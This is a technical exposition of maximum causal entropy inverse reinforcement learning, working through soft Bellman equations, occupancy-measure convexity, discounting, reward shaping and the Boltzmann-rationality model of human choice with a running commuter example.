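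Gleave and Toyer use the probabilities of single actions, as the derivation above does. For the commuter these are $x$, the probability of joining the motorway, and $y$, the probability of staying on at the Junction. Her expected mileage is $x + xy$, which is not linear in $x$ and $y$. A driver who always exits early ($x = 1$, $y = 0$) averages one mile, and so does one who tosses a coin between the back road and the full motorway ($x = 1/2$, $y = 1$). The policy halfway between them ($x = 0.75$, $y = 0.5$) averages 1.125 miles and so doesn't match the counts. The set of permitted policies is therefore not convex.

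Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences. On this map, these are the probabilities of the three routes, which are (0, 1, 0) for the first driver and (1/2, 0, 1/2) for the second. Their midpoint, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), still averages one mile and corresponds to joining with probability 3/4 and then staying on with probability 1/3.

The same holds when outcomes are random. Expected feature counts are sums of $P(A \,\|\, S)$ multiplied by known constants, so the feature-matching constraints are linear. Causal entropy is a sum of terms of the form $-p\log p$ with nonnegative weights, so it is concave. Further linear constraints ensure that no action depends on a later state.

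Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, also trace the non-convexity to feature matching. They remove it with *occupancy measures*, which record how often the demonstrator is in each state and takes each action. For a finite horizon, write $\nu_t(s,a)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$ and taking action $a$. Then the expected counts are $\sum \nu_t(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$, the causal entropy is

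$$-\sum_{t,s,a} \nu_t(s,a)\log\frac{\nu_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu_t(s,a')}$$

and the fraction inside the logarithm is the policy. This description needs far fewer numbers than a list of sequences. For the earlier chain of thirty junctions, it takes one number per road instead of one per path.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term *hidden convexity* for problems that become convex after a nonlinear but invertible change of variables. Convexity in these variables can also make the answer unique, because a strictly convex objective has exactly one minimum if the permitted set is compact and nonempty, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. Occupancy measures don't determine the policy in states that the demonstrator never reaches.

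This result also applies to the step-by-step derivation, even though the problem is not convex in that derivation's variables. For a given $\theta$, the maximum of the Lagrangian does not depend on how we describe the policies, so $g(\theta)$ is the same function in either set of variables. Under the two conditions above, the convex description guarantees that the minimum of $g$ equals the maximum causal entropy. The soft Bellman policy is therefore a global maximum, not just a point where the derivative is zero.

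Path entropy's bias towards unpredictable outcomes is a better reason than convexity to prefer causal entropy. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) contrasts the two by describing the maximisation of path entropy as non-convex. But by the chain rule, the entropy of a finite path of states and actions differs from causal entropy only by terms that are constant or linear in the occupancy measure. Path entropy is therefore concave in the same variables when the transitions are held fixed.

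### Processes that never end

Occupancy measures also work for processes without a last step, for which Anahtarci and colleagues point out that a formulation over whole paths becomes ill-defined. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the causal entropy stays finite. The observer can find the values by starting from any guess and applying the soft Bellman equations repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

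Some problems concern the average reward per step over an indefinite future and have no discount. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extended the method to such problems for very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. They credit Wu and colleagues with the version for a single agent in 2023. They define causal entropy as a long-run average,

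$$H(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(A_t \mid S_t)\big]$$

and their problem with linear rewards is again convex in the occupancy measure.

Without a discount, repeated updates may not converge, and the values are unique only up to an added constant. Alkır and colleagues solve this by subtracting a common part from the transition probabilities. The remaining probabilities sum to less than 1 and act much like a discount factor. Their method assumes that the starting state's influence fades over time under every policy, which discounted problems do not require.

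### A forecaster who sees one state at a time

The worst-case argument for a single prediction carries over to sequences. A forecaster predicts each action after seeing the states and actions so far. An opponent chooses how the demonstrator behaves, subject to matching the known feature counts, while the environment follows its known transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy solves

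$$\min_{P(A\|S)}\;\max_{\tilde P(A\|S)}\; -\sum_{A,S}\tilde P(A,S)\,\log P(A \,\|\, S)$$

where $\tilde P$ is the demonstrator's true behaviour and $P$ is the forecast. Their paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Read literally, it would have the forecaster give as little probability as possible to what the demonstrator does. The words around it describe the correct aim, as does the thesis abstract of Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, which claims that the method "minimizes worst-case predictive log-loss".

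The soft Bellman equations give a short proof. At each step, the log-loss of the soft policy is

$$-\log\pi_t(A_t \mid S_t) = V_t(S_t) - \theta\cdot\phi(S_t,A_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t,A_t\big]$$

Add these losses along the path and average over the demonstrator's behaviour. Because the next state follows the known odds, the expected value subtracted at one step cancels the value added at the next. This leaves

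$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\Big[-\sum_t \log\pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[V_0(S_0)] - \theta\cdot\tilde f$$

which is the same for every demonstrator who matches the counts. The commuter who averages 1.5 miles costs the forecaster 0.90 per morning whether she mixes all three routes or follows her employer's rota. If the forecaster announces any other policy, the opponent can choose the maximum causal entropy policy as the truth. Applying the inequality from the single prediction at every step then shows that her expected loss exceeds 0.90.

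*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) describes an equivalent guarantee for a gambler who bets on the actions of several players at uniform odds. Minimising the worst-case log-loss maximises the worst-case growth rate of the gambler's money.

The guarantee holds for demonstrators who remember everything that has happened, but not for those who know more about the future than the observer assumes. Suppose the driver hears about closures on the radio before she leaves and tries to join only when the entrance is open. Her attempts succeed every time instead of nine times in ten, so the terms no longer cancel. An observer who knew about the radio report could restore the guarantee by including it in the state.

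### A helicopter, a mechanic and a chase

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering, which produced five demonstrations of 100 time steps each. The states and actions were continuous, so an integral replaced the sum over actions. The features were squares and products of state variables such as position, so the 2004 guarantee covers any cost function built from those terms. For linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, the soft values are also quadratic and the recursion has a closed form.

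The researchers compared maximum causal entropy with maximum margin planning, the 2006 method from the taxi study. Each method inferred a cost function from the demonstrations, and the researchers measured how the optimal controller for that function performed under the original cost function. Maximum margin planning did poorly because, according to the researchers, no cost function makes the noisy demonstrations optimal. The controller from maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations.

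"Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy" states that its controller can never do worse than the demonstrations in the hovering task. The soft policy matches the demonstrator's performance, but it adds Gaussian noise to the actions of the controller that is optimal for the inferred costs. Removing that noise can only reduce a cost that penalises deviations from the hover point.

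No such guarantee holds for the commute. A driver may dislike motorways but still average 1.2 miles a day on them out of habit. Her multiplier is then positive, so the optimal policy for that weight takes the full motorway every morning, which suits her even less than her current routine.

The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates noisy demonstrations where maximum margin planning does not. But it left out the path-level model, so it provides no evidence that causal entropy works better than path entropy. A second test has the same limitation. In that test, a simulated mechanic tested and replaced car parts without seeing which had failed. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on the frequency of past actions, even with a tenth of the training data.

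A third test did compare the causal model with a path-level model that averages over future states. Three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid where attempted moves could fail. Each agent followed policies that were optimal for randomly chosen horizons, so neither model matched how the researchers had generated the data. In each of six settings, they trained both models on five sequences of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better.

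Ziebart and colleagues attribute the difference to the path-level model's optimistic assumptions about outcomes, which in this test effectively let an agent choose whether its move succeeds. The test was small and used only simulated agents, but it compared the two models under the conditions where their formulas differ.

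## What the soft Bellman equations compute

The soft Bellman equations compute action values $Q$ and state values $V$ backwards from the end of a path. The value $V$ of a state is the log-sum-exp of the action values in that state, and each action has probability $e^{Q-V}$.

### Three routes by hand

Suppose every road on the commuter's map has a reward of zero. At Work nothing remains to collect, so its value is 0. At the Junction, exiting and staying on both have $Q = 0$, so

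$$V(\text{Junction}) = \log(e^0 + e^0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

At Home, the back road has $Q = 0$ and joining the motorway has $Q = \log 2$, so

$$V(\text{Home}) = \log(e^0 + e^{\log 2}) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$$

The driver therefore joins the motorway with probability $2/3$, and each route again has probability $1/3$. With zero rewards, $e^V$ is the number of routes from a state to Work.

When routes differ in length, $e^V$ becomes a weighted count. Zimmermann and Frejinger work through a small network where the reward of a road is minus its length. From node 1, a driver can reach node 4 by a direct road of length 2 or another of length 6. She can also go to node 2, at a distance of 1, and finish from there by a road of length 2 or a detour of length 3. The value at node 2 is $\log(e^{-2} + e^{-3}) = -1.69$. At node 1 it is

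$$\log(e^{-2} + e^{-6} + e^{-1-1.69}) = -1.58$$

The ordinary Bellman value would be −2, the negative of the shortest route's length. The soft value is 0.42 higher because it also includes the other three routes. The driver goes to node 2 with probability 0.331 and takes the shorter road from there with probability 0.731, so that route has probability 0.331 × 0.731 = 0.242. Dividing $e^{-3}$ by the sum of $e^{-\text{length}}$ over all four routes gives the same number.

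### Why the two forms coincide

This agreement holds on every map with certain outcomes, a fixed start and no discounting. If action $a_t$ leads from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ for certain, then $Q_t(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$. Multiplying the action probabilities along a path therefore gives

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} e^{Q_t - V_t} = \exp\Big\{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)\big)\Big\} = \frac{e^{\sum_t r_t}}{e^{V_0(s_0)}}$$

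Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The final value is zero, which leaves only $V_0(s_0)$. Since $V_0(s_0)$ is the same for every path, $e^{V_0(s_0)}$ must be the normalising constant $Z$. This gives the path-level formula of 2008.

The start has to be fixed because $V_0$ depends on it. Suppose a driver leaves from Home on half her mornings and from a friend's house on the other half. Home has three routes to Work and the friend's house has one. With zero rewards and one normalising constant for all paths, the path-level formula gives a probability of 3/4 that she leaves from Home, because three of the four routes start there. The causal form keeps the true proportion of one half.

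*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) still uses the recursion to avoid listing every route. Zimmermann and Frejinger tested the effect of an incomplete list on simulated travellers in a network with 15 routes and a true travel-time coefficient of −2.00. The estimate was −2.15 both with the recursion and with a path-level model that included all 15 routes. With lists of five and eight routes, the path-level estimation failed to converge and stopped at +3.35 and +2.00 respectively, values that would imply travellers prefer longer travel times.

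### What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, the values along the path no longer cancel. The logarithm of a path's probability under the soft policy becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - V_t(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V_0(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} V_t(s_t)$$

A path-level formula with discounted rewards would have $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ minus a constant. The two differ even when all rewards are zero. Joining the motorway is then worth $\gamma \log 2$, so the driver joins with probability $2^\gamma/(1 + 2^\gamma)$:

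| Discount factor | Back road | Early exit | Full motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The path-level formula gives 1/3 in every row. In the last row the driver ignores everything after her next turn, which produces the same split as the softmax over optimal values.

The models also give different probabilities for late choices. If a motorway mile is worth 1, the soft policy makes staying on at the Junction 2.7 times as likely as exiting. The discounted path-level formula, with $\gamma = 0.9$, makes it 2.5 times as likely. If the same final choice came after ten earlier decisions, the path-level ratio would fall to 1.4, while the soft policy's would still be 2.7.

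Gleave and Toyer restore the match by raising the probability of the action at each time $t$ to the power $\gamma^t$ and multiplying the results. They call this product a *discounted likelihood* and note that it isn't a normalised probability distribution. For the commuter with $\gamma = 0.9$, each of the three routes has a discounted likelihood of 0.349, so the total is 1.047. Rescaling them to 1/3 each would make them sum to 1, but the driver following the soft policy would still take the back road 34.9% of the time.

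Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) overlook this difference in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward, and present the discounted soft Bellman policy as satisfying that condition. They then order demonstrations for a learner either by reward or by probability, treating these as two interpretations of the same objective. The two orders could differ even without discounting, because their grid demonstrations began in 100 different cells and $V_0$ varies with the starting cell. In practice, the choice between the two orders hardly affected the results. On three grids, both left final errors in the feature counts of 0.022 to 0.030, compared with 0.044 to 0.053 for a random order.

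The best discount factor for modeling pedestrians' routes may be close to 1. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) reports that its model fitted slightly better with a factor between 0.96 and 0.99 than with no discounting, and steadily worse as the factor fell below 0.96. At 0.96, the commuter's back road would have a probability of 0.340 instead of 0.333. This difference can grow on longer trips because every intermediate state contributes to it.

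### The value of having options

Suppose a driver can take a road worth 2 or turn into a district with ten onward roads worth 0 each. The district's soft value is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, so she turns into it with probability

$$\frac{10}{10 + e^2} = 0.575$$

A driver who maximised reward would never enter the district. The road worth 2 is still the most likely single route, at 42.5%, while each of the ten roads through the district gets 5.7%. At the first turn, however, the probabilities of those ten roads add up, so the driver heads for the district 57.5% of the time. In general, $n$ equally good continuations add $\log n$ to a state's value.

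Designers of learning agents sometimes want this bonus. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target in a maze with two passages that looked alike at first, one of which was blocked. Every run of their soft method found the open passage, compared with 60% of runs of a standard method with a deterministic policy. An agent that hasn't yet discovered which passage is open has good reason to keep trying both, while a commuter who knows her map has less reason to vary her route.

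In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020) call travellers in the standard model "choice-loving", because adding any option, however bad, raises the value of a junction. They subtract $\kappa \log n$ from the value of a junction with $n$ exits. In the example above, the probability of entering the district falls from 57.5% at $\kappa = 0$ to 30% at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 12% at $\kappa = 1$.

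At $\kappa = 1$ the bonus for equal options disappears, and the three routes of the commute get 50%, 25% and 25%. Minimising the policy's divergence from uniformly random turns, instead of maximising its entropy, gives the same result. A poor option can now reduce a junction's value. If the only road onward is worth 0, adding one worth −3 lowers the value to −0.64, whereas the standard recursion would raise it to 0.05.

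Knies and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from GPS data on a real road network and concluded that travellers show choice aversion. But they also present the penalty as a correction for overlapping routes. A positive estimate could therefore mean that drivers dislike complicated junctions, or only that routes through the same junction share drawbacks that the data don't record.

### The rationality coefficient and the scale of reward

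The size of the option bonus depends on how closely choices follow reward. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ controls this:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

So far $\beta$ has been 1. Some papers, including *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), use its inverse, the *temperature*. At $\beta = 5$, the district with ten roads is worth $(\log 10)/5 = 0.46$, and the driver enters it with probability $10/(10 + e^{10})$, or 0.05%. With $n$ actions, the soft value of a state lies between the best action's value and that value plus $(\log n)/\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, $(\log n)/\beta$ goes to zero, so the recursion approaches the ordinary Bellman equation.

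At the other extreme, as $\beta$ approaches zero, rewards stop mattering but the number of options still matters. The commuter takes each of the three routes a third of the time, so she joins the motorway on two mornings in three. On this map, the soft policy is therefore uniform over routes, which gives different probabilities from a coin toss at every junction.

Multiplying the first two equations by $\beta$ shows that the observer can't separate it from the reward:

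$$\beta Q = \beta r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\beta V], \qquad \beta V = \log\sum_a e^{\beta Q}$$

These are the original soft Bellman equations with reward $\beta r$, so the policy depends on $\beta$ and $r$ only through their product. The commuter who averages 1.5 miles has a multiplier of 0.83, so she may value a mile at 0.83 and choose with $\beta = 1$, or value it at 0.166 and choose with $\beta = 5$. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 sets the unit of reward. Comparing two drivers' weights then also requires assuming that both are equally consistent in their choices.

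Gleave and Toyer point out that doubling every reward, which leaves an optimal policy unchanged, tends to make a soft policy less random.

### Convergence when the process never ends

For a process without a last step, the observer applies the equations repeatedly to an initial guess. This converges when the discount factor is below 1.

Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. Averages over next states then also differ by at most $d$, and action values by at most $\gamma d$. Log-sum-exp cannot widen that gap. It never falls when an action value rises, and adding a constant $c$ to every action value adds exactly $c$ to the result:

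$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a) + c} = c + \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

If each action value under the first guess exceeds its counterpart under the second by at most $\gamma d$, then the first log-sum-exp also exceeds the second by at most $\gamma d$. The same holds with the guesses swapped. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most $\gamma$.

Such an update is a *contraction*, which has exactly one fixed point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 rounds reduce any initial error by a factor of at least 1,000. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) credits Bloem and Bambos (2014) with the proof for state values and adapts it to action values. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the result for more general spaces of states and actions, provided the rewards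 are bounded.

The option bonus accumulates in endless processes. If a driver faces two equivalent roads at every step and receives no reward on either, her value satisfies $V = \log 2 + \gamma V$, so $V = (\log 2)/(1-\gamma)$. This is 6.9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Without discounting, the value would grow by 0.69 every round and never converge.

Without discounting, values can be finite in a network with loops if the loops carry a large enough penalty. Zimmermann and Frejinger add a road from the detour in their four-route network back to node 1, which creates a loop of length 3.5. The value at node 1 rises slightly, from −1.58 to −1.55, although the new road leads only backwards. Drivers in the model complete the loop at least once on 3% of trips.

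### Rewards that produce the same soft policy

Some changes to the reward have no effect on a soft policy. Give every state a number $h(s)$, called its *potential*, and pay the driver the discounted potential of the state she enters minus that of the state she leaves:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this *potential-based shaping* leaves optimal policies unchanged. Gleave and Toyer extend the result to soft policies. The proof consists of checking that the new values are $Q' = Q - h$ and $V' = V - h$. Substituting $V - h$ for the next state's value gives

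$$Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) - h(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s') + V(s') - h(s')\big] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

Subtracting $h(s)$ from every action's $Q$ value also subtracts it from their log-sum-exp, so $V'(s) = V(s) - h(s)$. The difference $Q' - V'$ therefore equals $Q - V$, and every action keeps its probability. If the process ends, the final states need a potential of zero, because their value is zero under both rewards.

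On the commuter's map, let the Junction have a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of zero. With no discounting, the reward for joining the motorway rises by 5, and the reward for each of the two ways of leaving theJunction falls by 5. Every route's total reward stays the same, so an observer can't tell the new rewards from the old ones by watching the driver. The potential has one free number per state, which accounts for the $n$ free numbers that Cao and colleagues counted.

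Restricting the form of the reward can remove this freedom. If the reward depends only on motorway miles, no potential turns one weight into another, because the back road and the early exit's last stretch must both keep zero reward. Gleave and Toyer prove a related result for rewards that depend only on the state. When outcomes are certain, the soft policy determines such a reward up to a constant, provided that chains of shared predecessors link all the states. A grid where every move goes to a neighbouring square fails this condition. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so adding one bonus to all white squares and another to all black ones doesn't affect behaviour. The grid meets the condition if the agent can also stay put.

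### Fitting the multiplier

To infer $\theta$ from demonstrations, the observer repeats a loop:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current $\theta$ to get the policy.
2. Roll the policy forward from the start, using $\rho_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a}\rho_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of being in each state.
3. Add up the expected feature counts, $f(\theta) = \sum_{t,s,a}\rho_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$.
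4. Compare them with the demonstrator's average $\tilde f$ and replace $\theta$ with $\theta + \eta\,(\tilde f - f(\theta))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose police close the motorway entrance one morning in ten and the driver averages 1.35 miles. Joining then has the value $0.9\,(\theta + V(\text{Junction}))$, because it leads to the motorway only nine times in ten. With a step size of 1, the loop proceeds as follows:

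| Round | θ | Chance of trying to join | Chance of staying on at the Junction | Expected miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.651 | 0.500 | 0.879 |
| 2 | 0.471 | 0.783 | 0.616 | 1.139 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.831 | 0.664 | 1.245 |
| 4 | 0.787 | 0.852 | 0.687 | 1.294 |
| Limit | 0.914 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 1.350 |

Without closures, a driver who averages 1.5 miles has a multiplier of 0.83. If she kept the same habits after the closures began, she would average 1.35 miles, but her multiplier would rise to 0.91 because the model predicts that closures will discourage her from trying to join.

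The step in the loop follows the gradient of the likelihood. If transitions in the data are as frequent as their true probabilities imply, the intermediate values cancel on average, as in the worst-case proof, and the average log-probability of the driver's choices is

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \mathbb{E}[V_0(S_0)]$$

The derivative of log-sum-exp is the average of the derivatives inside it, weighted by the action probabilities, so

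$$\nabla V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\Big(\phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla V_{t+1}(s')\Big)$$

Applying this repeatedly until the end of the path gives the expected sum of features under the policy. Hence $\nabla V_0$, averaged over start states, is $f(\theta)$, and $\nabla L = \tilde f - f(\theta)$. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) starts directly from the likelihood. It describes an earlier argument for the equivalence as heuristic because that argument used an approximate distribution over paths.

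With discounting, the cancellation requires weighting each log-probability by $\gamma^t$, as in Gleave and Toyer's discounted likelihood. Troussard and colleagues pair the unweighted likelihood with the gradient for discounted counts. Both have their optimum at the true weights if the demonstrator follows the soft policy, but they can give different weights if she doesn't.

### Replacing the linear reward with a neural network

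The likelihood is still well defined when a neural network computes the reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ from raw inputs such as images. Its gradient becomes

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(S_t,A_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(S_t,A_t)\Big]$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is the fixed list of features $\phi$. For a network, the gradient changes whenever $\theta$ does, so the loop no longer matches averages that the observer chose in advance. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge that the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies, though they say the method still appears to work well in practice. The observer also loses the 2004 guarantee of equal expected reward and the worst-case guarantee on log-loss, because both depend on feature matching.

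She also can no longer be sure that the search will find the best fit. Suppose the reward for a motorway mile is $\theta^2$ instead of $\theta$, and the driver averages 1.5 miles on the map without closures. At $\theta = 0$ the model's expected distance is only 1 mile, but the gradient is $2\theta \times 0.5 = 0$, so a search that starts there stops immediately. The settings $\theta = 0.91$ and $\theta = -0.91$ fit equally well. A real network has many more parameters and many more places where the search can stop.

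Even if the resulting policy performs well, that may reveal little about the reward. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations treat the reward after an episode ends as zero, and that some network architectures can produce only positive rewards before then. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant positive reward for every step before the episode ends is enough to produce seemingly competent movement. A network that had learned nothing from the demonstrations could therefore still produce a policy that seems competent.

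## From a rule for predictors to a model of people, 2010 to 2026

In 2010, the soft Bellman equations were a rule for predicting a demonstrator's actions. They limited an observer's worst-case prediction loss when she knew only some averages of the demonstrator's behavior. Researchers now also use the equations to describe how people choose, usually under the name *Boltzmann rationality*.

Using the model to describe a driver assumes more than using it to forecast her routes. In a forecast, the commuter's multiplier of 0.83 only summarises her average of 1.5 miles of motorway. In a description, it means that she values each mile at 0.83 and that this value governs her choices. If so, and the city opened a route with three miles of motorway, she would take it 2.3 times as often as the two-mile route, whereas a driver who follows her employer's rota would ignore the new route.

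### Two histories of one formula

The psychological reading is older than maximum entropy IRL. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace it to an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. By 2007, a year before the path-level formulation, researchers were using it to infer goals and rewards. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) list 2007 papers by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe and by Ramachandran and Amir alongside the 2008 paper. They write that these works, "with different motivations, converged" on the formula.

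Later papers often merge the motivations for Boltzmann policies. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe Boltzmann rationality as the prediction that "a human will act out a trajectory" with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They cite Luce and the 2010 paper on causal entropy together, although Luce made an assumption about how people choose and the 2010 paper proved a guarantee for forecasters. They also write the formula for whole paths with discounted rewards and equate it with the soft policy, but the two are equal only when outcomes are certain and there is no discounting.

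Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, presents the human model itself as the solution to a maximum entropy problem. Gleave and Toyer describe a demonstrator who maximises her return plus an entropy bonus. This can produce the same policy, but it makes entropy part of what the demonstrator wants rather than a measure of the observer's uncertainty, as it was for Jaynes.

Lerner points out that a suitable cost function can produce any distribution over paths, so with a flexible enough reward the formula can fit anyone's behaviour. If a driver takes the three routes with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then rewards of log 0.2, log 0.5 and log 0.3 reproduce those probabilities exactly. The formula is therefore testable as a model of people only if the reward is known in advance or restricted, as in the taxi study, which limited it to 22 features.

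### Derivations that start with the chooser

Luce assumed that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If a driver takes the motorway twice as often as the back road, she still does so after a third route opens. Each option then has a fixed weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Bobu and colleagues get the exponential by also assuming that the weight is the exponential of the reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gets it by assuming that the odds depend only on the difference in value. If a one-unit advantage gives odds of 3 to 1, a two-unit advantage must give 9 to 1, because the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, and only an exponential behaves this way. The argument needs at least three options, since many other rules also satisfy this assumption when there are only two.

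In a *random utility* model, the driver always takes the option she likes best that day. Option $i$ has a value $q_i$ that the observer can know, plus a personal term that varies from day to day. Suppose these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which a term falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Multiplying the density of option $i$'s total at $x$ by the chance that every other total is lower, and adding up over all $x$, gives

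$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{q_i - x}\exp\big(-Z e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{e^{q_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{q_j}$$

According to Pitis, Yellott showed in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent noise of this kind, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom.

Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in 1987. His decision-maker receives new Gumbel terms at every step and plans ahead, knowing that she will see each step's terms before she chooses. The expected value of her best option is $\log\sum_j e^{q_j}$ plus a constant, so planning ahead leads to the soft Bellman equations. Extra options therefore have value even if they are equally good on average, because one of them will usually suit the driver better on a given day.

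A third approach assumes that deliberation is costly. The chooser has a default policy $\pi_0$, such as a habit, and pays in proportion to how far her actual policy departs from it, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. She solves

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_a - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta q_a}$$

Pitis credits versions of this argument to Ortega and Braun (2013) and to Matejka and McKay (2015). The argument gives the plain Boltzmann formula only if the default is uniform. Suppose a driver's default, set by habit, is to take the back road 90% of the time, the motorway is worth 2 more, and $\beta = 1$. She takes the motorway on 45% of mornings, whereas a driver with a uniform default would take it on 88%. An observer who ignored her habit would conclude that she slightly prefers the back road.

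With a uniform default, a model with random utility and a model in which deliberation takes effort can predict the same choices, so the driver's route frequencies alone can't show which is true. But the two models have different implications for someone who wants to help her. Suppose she takes the back road although the motorway is worth more on average. In the random utility model, she had a reason the observer couldn't see, perhaps an errand, and a navigation app that rerouted her would make her worse off. In the deliberation model, she may have failed to work out the better route, and the app could save her the effort.

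### Good enough on average

Another derivation applies Jaynes's principle to a person whose rewards the observer knows. It starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited abilities *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. The observer represents this by supposing that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount $\epsilon$, and then picks the distribution with the most entropy:

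$$\max_p\; H(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i r_i = \max_i r_i - \epsilon$$

This is the die problem with rewards in place of spots. The solution is $p_i \propto e^{\beta r_i}$, where $\beta$ is the multiplier for the constraint. A smaller shortfall gives a larger $\beta$.

Take two options with rewards 1 and 0. The expected reward equals the probability of choosing the better one, so a shortfall of 0.1 means

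$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + 1} = 0.9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \log 9 \approx 2.20$$

A shortfall of 0.5 gives $\beta = 0$, which means random choice. A larger shortfall gives a negative $\beta$, which describes someone who favours the worse option.

The derivation gives $\beta$ a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that people who satisfice choose exponentially. The exponential comes from the observer's decision to maximise entropy, as it did in 1957. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and a driver accepts any route worth at least 0.5. If she takes each of the two acceptable routes half the time, she averages 0.8 and never takes the worst route. The Boltzmann distribution with the same average takes the worst route about 9% of the time.

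It is also unclear whether the shortfall or $\beta$ describes the person, because the relation between them depends on the list of options. If the list gains a second option worth 0, a shortfall of 0.1 requires $\beta = \log 18$ instead of $\log 9$.

### Valuing the ability to choose

Pitis starts from a conflict between the soft Bellman equations and the standard utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. By that rule, a coin toss between two roads each worth 0 is worth 0, but the soft value of the Junction is 0.69.

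If the model keeps the Boltzmann probabilities but drops the entropy bonus, an extra option can also make the driver worse off, even though she is free to ignore it. Suppose the only road onward is worth 0, and a second road worth −3 opens. With $\beta = 1$, she takes the second road 4.7% of the time, so her average falls from 0 to −0.14.

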